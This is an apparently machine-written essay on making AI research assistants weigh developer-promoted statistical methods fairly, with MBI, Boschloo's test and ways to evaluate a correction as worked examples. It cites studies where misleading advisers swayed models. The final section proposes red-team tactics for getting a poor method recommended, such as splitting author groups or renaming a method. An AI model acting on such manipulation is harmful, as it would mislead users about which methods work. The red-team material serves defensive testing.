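With one measurement per athlete, v is 1 and the margin is 0.94 standard deviations, which is larger than a "large" effect of 0.8. For changes between two measurements, Lohse and colleagues use a variance of 0.364, which narrows the margin to 0.57 and raises the chance of detecting a large effect to about 80%. The chance of detecting a moderate effect of 0.5 would still be only about 42%.

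Hopkins's own figures support the warning about sample size. In *Replacing statistical significance and non-significance with better approaches to sampling uncertainty*, he argues that MBI's error rates were acceptable in simulations with ten people per group. But he also says adequate precision requires 50 per group with MBI, and about 150 with conventional testing.

The rule about "very likely" results makes a large practical difference. With ten athletes per group measured twice and the usual threshold of 0.2, an observed difference of 0.39 standard deviations is enough for "likely", while "very likely" requires 0.67. *The associations between physical-test performance and match performance in women's Rugby Sevens* shows how to report the stricter version. It rejects a hypothesis about an effect's size only if the 90% interval falls entirely outside the hypothesized range.

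The user may also need help with published studies that used MBI. Lohse and colleagues reanalyzed one with this design, a trial of foam rolling after hard exercise with ten people in each group. At 48 hours, MBI gave a 92% chance that foam rolling had improved jump height, and the original paper called this a substantial increase. The 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 5.82 cm. Subtracting 92% from 100% gives a p-value of 0.08 for the hypothesis of no worthwhile increase, so the data rule out a substantial decrease but don't establish a gain. The trial included 39 such tests, with no correction for their number.

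Critics disagree about what is wrong with MBI, so the sample answer doesn't claim that they agree. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *the state of the art* (2018), agreed with Sainani that the developers' paper made no sense but objected to judging methods by their false-positive rates. Guidance within the field has also turned against MBI. *Recommendations for the design of randomized controlled trials in strength and conditioning* advises against using it and tells researchers to consider effect sizes and confidence intervals as well as p-values. It cites Sainani and Lohse as its evidence, so it shows opinion in the field but adds no new test. *Sports Metaresearch* says the method was well intended but its false-positive rates are often unacceptably high.

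### A rare test with good evidence

The researcher planning a trial with 34 patients per group needs a shorter answer:

> I recommend using Boschloo's exact test and naming it in the protocol. It limits false alarms as strictly as Fisher's exact test and never has less power. Few trials use it, so it would help to give reviewers a reference and the name of the software function.

A short proof supports "never". Suppose Fisher's test gives a p-value of x. If the treatments don't differ, then for any fixed total number of survivors, the chance of a Fisher p-value of x or less is at most x. Because this holds for every total, it holds on average over all totals, whatever the survival rate. Boschloo's p-value is the highest such average across the possible survival rates, so it can't exceed x. Boschloo's test therefore finds a significant difference whenever Fisher's does, and sometimes when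 Fisher's doesn't.

The proof doesn't cover other unconditional tests, so an assistant should recommend Boschloo's test by name and not the whole family.

### Saying who wrote what

"The developers wrote most of the favourable papers" can sound like an accusation even when it is accurate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which guides the reporting of randomised trials, is a useful model. It counts personal allegiances as well as money among conflicts of interest, and explains that a conflict means a risk of influence, not evidence of wrongdoing.

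The assistant should say how many of the favourable comparisons come from the method's developers and what that means for the user. For example: "Six of the eight favourable comparisons share an author with the method's original paper. I found no test by an outside group, so the gains may be smaller when you use the method." This is more informative than "the inventors heavily promote their method", and anyone can check it. The assistant should include the developers' reply if there is one, and describe the critics' connections in the same way.

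The assistant should also avoid repeating labels from either side, because they don't help the user choose a test. Hopkins and Batterham (2018), in *The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference*, call Sainani "an establishment statistician", and a correspondent on Gelman's blog calls Hopkins "the mastermind" behind the method.

An assistant should compare the names of a paper's authors with those of the method's developers, even if the paper declares no conflicts of interest. Authors may think such a statement covers only money and not mention that they invented the method. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers asked models to look for conflicts of interest in cancer papers, and the models, especially GPT-5 Nano, often relied on the papers' own statements that there were none.

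### Do models discount interested sources?

An assistant would need less help if models already took a source's motives into account. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether they do in three experiments. In a game about counting coloured dots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw another player's number, presented either as deliberate advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Both models moved their estimates further towards the observed answers than towards the advice, as people do.

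In the next experiment, people ranging from strangers to romantic partners recommended financial products, property or medical treatments, in return for rewards of up to $1,000. The researchers compared the models' ratings with a formula in which the speaker tries to maximise

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 to 1. Each model supplied its own ratings of goodwill and incentives, and the formula predicted how far the recommendation should sway it. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models. It was lower for models that reason at length before answering, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

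The results were much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names and asked three models to rate the products. Correlations with the formula were between −0.01 and 0.19. The fit was generally worse for longer transcripts, which suggests that other details reduced the influence of the sponsor's motive on the ratings. But the formula includes only goodwill and incentives, so a model that used relevant facts about the product would also score badly. A developer's paper is more like the YouTube segments than the tidy scenarios, because it is long and may never mention the author's stake.

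Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as picking the best deal from listings that included a scam. On their own, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. An adviser who knew the right answer then either helped or misled them. Helpful advice raised the success rate to 91%, but misleading advice lowered it by 41 percentage points.

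The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated following the helpful advice 0.54 on average and following the misleading advice −0.47. But they evidently didn't use that judgement when choosing what to do, much as GPT-5.5 recognised that two papers came from one trial but still counted them separately. Developers aren't trying to mislead anyone, though, so an assistant that learned to resist them as it would a scammer would give worse advice.

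### Where to make the correction

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking models to consider why the YouTube channel was recommending the product, and the correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31. Robinson and colleagues warned models that advice might be manipulative, which recovered 18 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice but lost 16 points when the advice was good. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess sources' credibility and ignore repetition, which weakened the effect of repeated claims but usually didn't remove it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports that simple prompts often fail to override models' preferences for particular sources.

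Robinson and colleagues got a better result by dividing the work. One call to the model extracted the action the adviser recommended, another rated that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chose an action without any advice. A program then combined the three. This recovered 36 points under misleading advice but lost 17 under good advice.

The program's settings help explain that drawback. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and after one piece of advice with a positive rating v it becomes 0.5 + v²/4. The program follows advice that conflicts with the model's own choice only if trust exceeds the model's estimated ability. If that estimate is 0.7, v must be at least about 0.9 before the program follows conflicting advice, so it rejects a lot of good advice. A designer could set the ability estimate lower for specialised methods, where the developers probably know more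 than the assistant.

Another option is to give the model a table of evidence with one row for each group of related papers. The columns would list the authors, any new data, whether the authors were testing their own method, and the result. An experiment by Schuster and colleagues suggests why this could work. When two social media accounts made the same claim in separate tables, models' answers shifted towards it by an average of 34 percentage points. When a single table listed both accounts, the shift was only 6 points, although the claim had just as many supporters.

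The table should also state which papers are related, because Krishna and colleagues found that this stopped GPT-5.5 from counting one trial twice, though it did not stop some smaller models.

Software can already fill in some of the columns. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes a program that extracts funders and authors' industry ties from papers on three possible causes of cancer. When it reported that a company had funded a study, it was right 98% to 100% of the time, though that doesn't count the ties it missed. Finding out whether an author invented the method would take a separate check against the original paper.

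Re-ranking search results, for example by moving neutral comparisons to the top, works with any model and needs no change to the prompt, but neither the model nor the user sees what has dropped off the list. If the software wrongly merges two groups, a good method can disappear. The search should therefore keep at least one document for every plausible method, and the assistant should be able to show what it left out.

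Training can change a model's behavior more thoroughly. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. It also worked for types of source that weren't in the training data.

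In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models to weigh experimental results. Each model read up to 16 related findings in biology and gave the probability that a further hypothesis was true. The researchers scored models by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than 0.25, while the best trained model scored 0.177. But when the researchers left one of the three areas of biology out of the training, the model kept only 26% to 70% of its advantage in that area. They also built both the benchmark and the winning model, so the result comes from the method's own developers.

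For most designers, the best place to start is the evidence table with a short rule for using it. The table is easier to inspect than training or re-ranking, and users can correct wrong rows.

### Report opinion or judge the evidence?

The procedure bases recommendations on merit, which assumes that an assistant can judge merit. Some would prefer the assistant to report the balance of opinion in the field and leave the judging to experts. Users can check such a report and use it to anticipate what reviewers will say. If the assistant judges methods itself and gets one wrong, it could repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

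Evidence supports this caution. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind expert medical reviews. Even the leading models disagreed with the reviews in at least 37% of cases, and they weren't sceptical enough of badly designed studies. Those models are now old, but the newer ones Igoe and colleagues tested gave unreliable probabilities.

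One reason to judge the evidence rather than report opinion is that a few laboratories and reviews can make a weak claim look like settled knowledge, as Greenberg's study of citations showed. An assistant that reports opinion also has to choose whose opinion counts, and sports scientists who used MBI would have given a different answer from statisticians. Few people have an opinion on a new method yet, so reporting opinion would nearly always favour the old one. Models also have some ability to judge evidence. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, the two leading models ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time, and their main fault was giving probabilities that were too low.

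What the assistant tells the user should depend largely on whether anyone can check its judgement. MBI's error rates and Boschloo's advantage over Fisher's test can be calculated, so the assistant should do the calculations, show the steps and base its recommendation on the result, even against majority opinion. For multisystemic therapy, the reviews disagree and nobody has separated the effect of the developers' supervision from bias, so the assistant should report both reviews, say who wrote each, and tell the clinic manager that the evidence doesn't show which is right.

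## Testing whether the correction improves advice

To test whether an evidence table with a short rule for using it improves advice, a designer can ask the same assistant the same questions with and without this correction and compare the answers. The test is needed because the count-once instruction also sounded like an improvement, yet it made some models' answers worse. The questions must have defensible right answers, which can come from invented literatures, past disputes that later evidence settled, or experts.

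### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what could go right or wrong:

- unwarranted recommendations, where the assistant recommends a promoted method that the evidence doesn't support for the user's problem
- false suppression of a method that was right for the user's problem
- error in stated adoption, the gap between the share of outsiders who use a method according to the assistant and the share that researchers have measured
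- quality of the final choice, or how much worse the recommended method performs than the best one available.

Errors in estimating a method's adoption are easiest to compare as ratios. An assistant that says 10% when the true figure is 2% has overstated adoption fivefold. An answer of 68% when the true figure is 60% is also off by eight percentage points, but it is barely misleading. The assistant needs to give a number because evaluators can't score a phrase like "widely used".

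The last measure shows how much an error matters. If the best test for a trial has 80% power, an unwarranted recommendation of a test with 79% power does almost no harm, but recommending one with 40% power could ruin the trial.

### When the correction pays

Suppose a designer tests a correction on 600 questions, each involving a method promoted mainly by its developers. The method is the wrong choice for 400 of them and the right choice for 200.

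| | Without correction | With correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted recommendations (400 questions) | 100 (25%) | 52 (13%) | −12 points |
| Correct recommendations of the promoted method (200 questions) | 140 (70%) | 118 (59%) | −11 points |

The correction prevents 48 errors and causes 22, so it seems worthwhile. But the designer chose the mix of questions, and real users may ask a different mix. Let q be the share of real cases in which the promoted method is right. If both kinds of error cost the same, the correction pays when

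0.12 × (1 − q) > 0.11 × q

which means q must be below 0.12/0.23, or about 52%.

In the neutral comparisons that Buchka and colleagues collected, newer methods beat older ones about 64% of the time. If promoted methods were right that often, the correction would prevent about 43 errors per 1,000 questions and cause about 70. A correction can therefore do well in a test and still make advice worse, though 64% is only a rough guide because a method can beat an older one without being the right recommendation.

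If one false suppression does k times as much harm as one unwarranted recommendation, the threshold becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.11k). It falls to 35% when k is 2 and rises to 69% when k is 0.5. A designer should choose k separately for each field, because missing the only effective treatment harms a patient far more than missing a slightly better test harms a user.

The threshold is uncertain too, and the totals don't show by how much, because some answers get better while others get worse. Suppose that 60 unwarranted recommendations disappeared and 12 new ones appeared, and that the assistant lost 30 correct recommendations and gained 8. If b answers change one way and c the other among n questions, the standard error of the net change is

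√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 2 percentage points for the unwarranted recommendations and 3 for the correct ones. The 95% interval for the threshold then runs from about 37% to 67%, so even with 600 questions, the test couldn't show whether the correction would help or harm in a field where promoted methods are right 64% of the time.

The real interval would be even wider if the 600 questions covered only 30 methods, because answers about the same method tend to be right or wrong together. Adding new methods therefore narrows the interval more than adding questions about the same ones.

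### Why matching actual use is a poor target

Scoring an assistant by how closely its recommendations match what researchers use can penalise correct advice, although it would be much easier because it needs no judgement about merit. Suppose 90% of eligible studies use a standard test that is right for 60% of questions, and 10% use a rarer test that is right for the other 40%. An assistant that recommended the tests at random in proportion to their use would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If it always recommended the standard test, it would be right 60% of the time. An assistant that was right every time would recommend the rarer test four times as often as researchers use it, and would look badly biased by this score.

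Matching actual use is a sensible target only when the user asks what other people do. For other questions, a high prominence ratio is a reason to check the answers, but it doesn't measure how bad they are.

How often a model follows the correction is an equally poor target. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 always followed Shao and colleagues' count-once rule and got worse, while GPT-6 Luna rarely followed it and improved.

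### Controlled literatures

The easiest test uses an invented method, because models' training data already covers the real ones. The designer writes two versions of a set of short papers comparing the invented method with an established one. The favourable papers are credited to the method's developers in one version and to unconnected teams in the other. The results, sample sizes, journals and citation counts stay the same. The designer draws author names at random from a single list and removes phrases such as "our method", which would wrongly suggest in the second version that the developers wrote the papers.

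Jinadu and colleagues used a similar swap to study prestige, and kept the papers in the same order in every version so that position couldn't explain a change. Running each unchanged prompt twice also helps. If recommendations change 30% of the time after the swap and 12% of the time between identical prompts, only about 18 percentage points are likely to come from the authors' names.

How much the answer should change depends on the other evidence. Suppose the new method starts with a 50% chance of being better. As in the earlier example, suppose its developers report a win 99% of the time when it is better and 87% of the time when it isn't. An independent team's small test favours it 80% of the time when it is better and 20% when it isn't, and a large neutral test gives the right answer 99% of the time. These rates are invented, but they fix the correct probability that the new method is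 better after one favourable report:

| Large neutral test | Favourable report by the developers | Same report by an independent team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 80% |
| Finds the new method better | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Finds the new method worse | 1% | 4% |

Swapping the authors should therefore change the answer a lot in the top row and hardly at all in the others. An assistant whose answers never change is ignoring authorship. If its answers change just as much when a neutral test has settled the question, it is penalising developers regardless of the evidence.

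The designer should vary adoption separately, for example by including a survey in which either 2% or 40% of researchers use the method. Between the two versions, the assistant should change its adoption figure and perhaps its advice about persuading reviewers, but not its view of which method works better. With two options each for authorship, merit and adoption, every question has eight versions, and the designer needs each one with and without the neutral test.

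Asking for a probability after each document shows which papers the assistant relied on. Igoe and colleagues did this with biological findings, starting with no evidence at all to see what each model assumed beforehand. They measured the weight of each finding by the change in the log odds:

ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities before and after the model sees it. If a developers' report moves an assistant from 50% to 80%, the odds have quadrupled, although the invented rates justify raising them only by a factor of 1.14 (0.99/0.87). Igoe and colleagues found that models tended to overreact to evidence and that the order of the findings affected their answers. A designer should therefore use several orders, but keep the order the same within each pair of versions.

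Asking a model who wrote what can't replace these comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues found that models can identify the more reliable source without changing their choice. Good results on invented papers also may not carry over to real ones, just as Wu and colleagues' results in tidy scenarios didn't carry over to real advertisements.

### Replaying old decisions

Real literatures are messier, but they can also be used for testing, because neutral researchers have since evaluated some older methods. A designer can give the assistant only documents from before those evaluations, ask for advice, and score it against the later findings.

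Medicine has a precedent in cumulative meta-analysis, where researchers recalculate the combined result of all trials each time a new one appears. This shows what a careful reader could have known in any given year. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) covers 50 reports containing more than 1,500 of these analyses. In one early project, researchers compared such results for heart attack treatments with the advice in medical textbooks and found that the advice did not reflect strong evidence of both benefits and lethal effects.

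Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is a good test case. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it cut the odds of death after a heart attack by about a quarter. Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients, which ran until 1988, barely changed the estimate. An assistant given only the first eight trials should favour the drug.

The test should score the size of a claimed effect as well as its direction. Aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, shows why. In the first trial, which had 22 patients in 1987, the drug cut the odds of needing a transfusion by 97%. The combined results of the trials showed a reduction of 75% by 1992 and 66% by 2002. An assistant answering in 1987 could rightly have called the drug promising, but it should have included a warning with the 97% figure.

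The test needs both discredited and vindicated methods. If every method in it later failed, an assistant that rejected everything new would get a perfect score. Magnitude-based inference (MBI) could represent the failures, with the assistant seeing only documents up to 2014, before the critiques of 2015 and 2018. SMOTE could represent the successes, since a neutral benchmark later confirmed its basic claim. An assistant that can run code could calculate MBI's error rates without the critiques.

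Choosing famous cases in hindsight would bias the test. Clarke and colleagues found fewer and weaker examples of disappointing early results that later trials overturned, and they suggest that poor early results discourage further research. Methods that researchers wrongly abandoned may therefore never have been tested again, so a historical test will miss some cases of false suppression. The designer should list every method introduced in a field during a chosen period and report how many never received a neutral test.

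Later evidence can also be too weak to provide a right answer. Boulesteix and colleagues examined studies that compared existing ways of classifying patients from gene data. All but two used between 2 and 11 data sets, and it was unclear how the researchers had chosen them. The designer should mark such cases as unsettled and give credit for answers that express doubt.

### How later knowledge gets in

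Search can give an assistant an unintended advantage on a historical test by returning information from after the test date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for about 390 forecasting questions, using date filters meant to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

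Some pages had changed since they were first published, and some old articles had sidebars with recent headlines. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, a model's average squared error was 0.24 without the leaked pages, barely better than guessing 50% every time, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues.

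Fixed copies of documents avoid this problem. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts with a frozen collection of Reddit posts and shows the model only those written before the chosen date. Tests that use scientific papers also need copies from before that date, because authors revise their papers, as the developers of the integer-programming test did. The designer must also restore the citation counts from that time and remove later retraction notices.

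Training is harder to control. An assistant that has read the critiques of MBI can't give the advice it would have given in 2014, even if the designer tells it to. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Models did better on questions whose outcomes they could have seen in training, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. The models' written reasoning usually didn't mention later events, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

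Comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training ended is a common check for leaked answers, but Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that it doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' training, so none could have seen an answer. Four still did clearly better on the older questions. Models have more relevant background for events close to the end of their training, and this produces the same pattern as leaked answers.

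Zhang and Stadie offer two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden jump in accuracy right at the model's training cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually. The second is to compare the model with a similar one that couldn't have seen the answers. The second check is probably more practical here, because neutral tests of methods are rare and few will fall close to any one model's cutoff.

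Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort the scores. Suppose later tests discredited a method, and an assistant with no memory of them would have given that outcome a 40% chance. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves its answer halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Under Zhang and Stadie's model, the distortion is largest for surprising, widely discussed outcomes, which are also the cases a test designer is most likely to think of.

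Comparing answers with and without the correction removes some of the distortion, because both come from the same model. But if the assistant already rejects MBI from memory, the correction has no error to fix and will look useless.

Some researchers have trained models only on old text. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built one model for each year from 2013 to 2024, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve smaller ones for the same years. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a correction that helps them may do nothing for a leading assistant. Later text can also still get into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its date filter went by each source's main date, so later volumes of long-running periodicals could pass.

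In the cleanest version of the test, the designer asks today's assistant about methods that have no neutral test yet, stores the answers and scores them in a few years. By then the model will be out of date, but the evidence table and its rule may still be in use.

### Asking experts

Many real questions can't be settled by a calculation or a later trial. For these, the designer can show experts two answers to the same user's question, one with the correction and one without, unlabeled and in random order. Phrases such as "six of the eight comparisons share an author" may reveal which answer has the correction, so the designer should ask the experts to guess which is which and should report how often they were right.

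Experts have allegiances too. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) studied reviews at two computer-science conferences, allowing for differences in the papers' quality and the reviewers' expertise. At one conference, reviewers scored a paper about 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale if it cited their own work. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found a larger effect among authors. Although they had nothing to gain from their ratings, they rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than reviews that recommended rejecting it.

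Psychotherapy researchers have long recorded this kind of preference. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* combined results from 240 trials and found that the odds ratio in favour of a therapy was about 1.3 times as large when the investigators had an allegiance to it. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* suggests having supporters of each approach plan and supervise their own side of a trial.

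A panel can work in a similar way. Before showing panel members the answers, the designer should ask whether they have helped develop the method or a rival, taught or criticised the method, or published with its developers. The panel should include supporters, critics and people with no stake, and the report should give each group's ratings separately. If only the critics of MBI prefer the corrected answers, the correction may just have made the assistant sound more like them.

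Experts also often disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long AI-written reports answering computer-science questions and agreed with one another 55% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 58% agreement between experts who compared pairs of AI-written research reports. One expert's verdict on one answer is therefore weak evidence of that answer's quality.

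Averages over many answers are more useful. If experts prefer the corrected answer 58% of the time, a designer needs about 300 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the preference is real. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took 45–50 minutes to read and rank three reports. If each pair took half an hour, 300 comparisons would take 150 hours and cost about $4,700 at those experts' pay rate. Answers about a single statistical test would be much quicker to read.

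Hwang and colleagues advise using overall preferences to compare whole systems, and separate ratings to find out what is good or bad about an answer. Here, an expert could separately rate whether the recommended method suits the data, whether the adoption figure is right and whether the description of the authors is fair. An overall preference would mix these together, and might partly reflect how familiar the recommended method is. The designer should publish the spread of ratings as well as the average, because an average of 3 out of 5 could come from everyone giving a 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5.

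### Testing each model separately

A correction that works for one model can harm another, so the designer can't rely on someone else's test. During testing, the assistant should also answer in the format users will see. When Shao and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment and told the models not to show any reasoning, the number of almost exactly right answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The later date could explain some of the fall, but no correction had changed.

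Before running the test, the designer should decide the smallest improvement that would justify the extra cost and delay. Shao and colleagues recommend adopting an instruction only if the whole confidence interval lies above that minimum. The designer also needs some questions not used to develop the correction, since repeated adjustments will otherwise fit it to the test.

Cost shouldn't stop a designer from running this test with short questions. Running Shao and colleagues' full set of 14,400 prompts cost between $0.43 and $80 for each of four commercial models. Prompts that contain whole papers would cost far more, but the designer could use a smaller sample and rerun it whenever the company updates the model.

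### Authors who adapt

A correction that becomes well known may change how people write. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether authors would adapt to one like this, but they do respond to similar incentives. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a survey in which more than 40% of authors said they would add unnecessary citations when submitting to a journal known for asking for them, and 15% said they would add citations of marginal importance to grant proposals.

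Writers can also adapt to AI search. Jinadu and colleagues describe one study in which adding citations, statistics and quotations to a web page made it up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers. In a later benchmark, most such techniques had little effect, and the gains cancelled out as more people used them. An author who tries to influence an assistant may therefore fail, but designers shouldn't assume so.

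To test this, the designer can give a second team the correction's rules and ask it to get a poor method recommended without producing any new evidence. The team might:

- divide one group's papers among authors who never publish together
- give the method a new name
- have a former student write a review that relies entirely on the developers' data
- reword the papers so that they no longer look related.

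Suppose the team's changes raise the corrected assistant's rate of unwarranted recommendations from 13% to 21%, compared with 25% for the uncorrected assistant. The correction then reduces that rate by only 4 percentage points instead of 12, but still reduces the rate of correct recommendations by 11 points. It would improve advice overall only if promoted methods were right in less than 0.04/(0.04 + 0.11), or about 27%, of cases.

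A rival might instead try to make a good method look self-promoted, for example by publishing a weak test under names with no visible link to the rival's own method. The second team should try this too and measure false suppression. After any change meant to block either trick, the designer has to rerun the original questions, because stricter rules for linking authors could also penalise honest groups.

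Developers who want a recommendation could adapt to the correction in welcome ways, such as by sharing their code, registering their plans in advance or asking outsiders to run a test. A correction that requires new data from an unconnected team is much harder to satisfy without such steps than one that counts author names.
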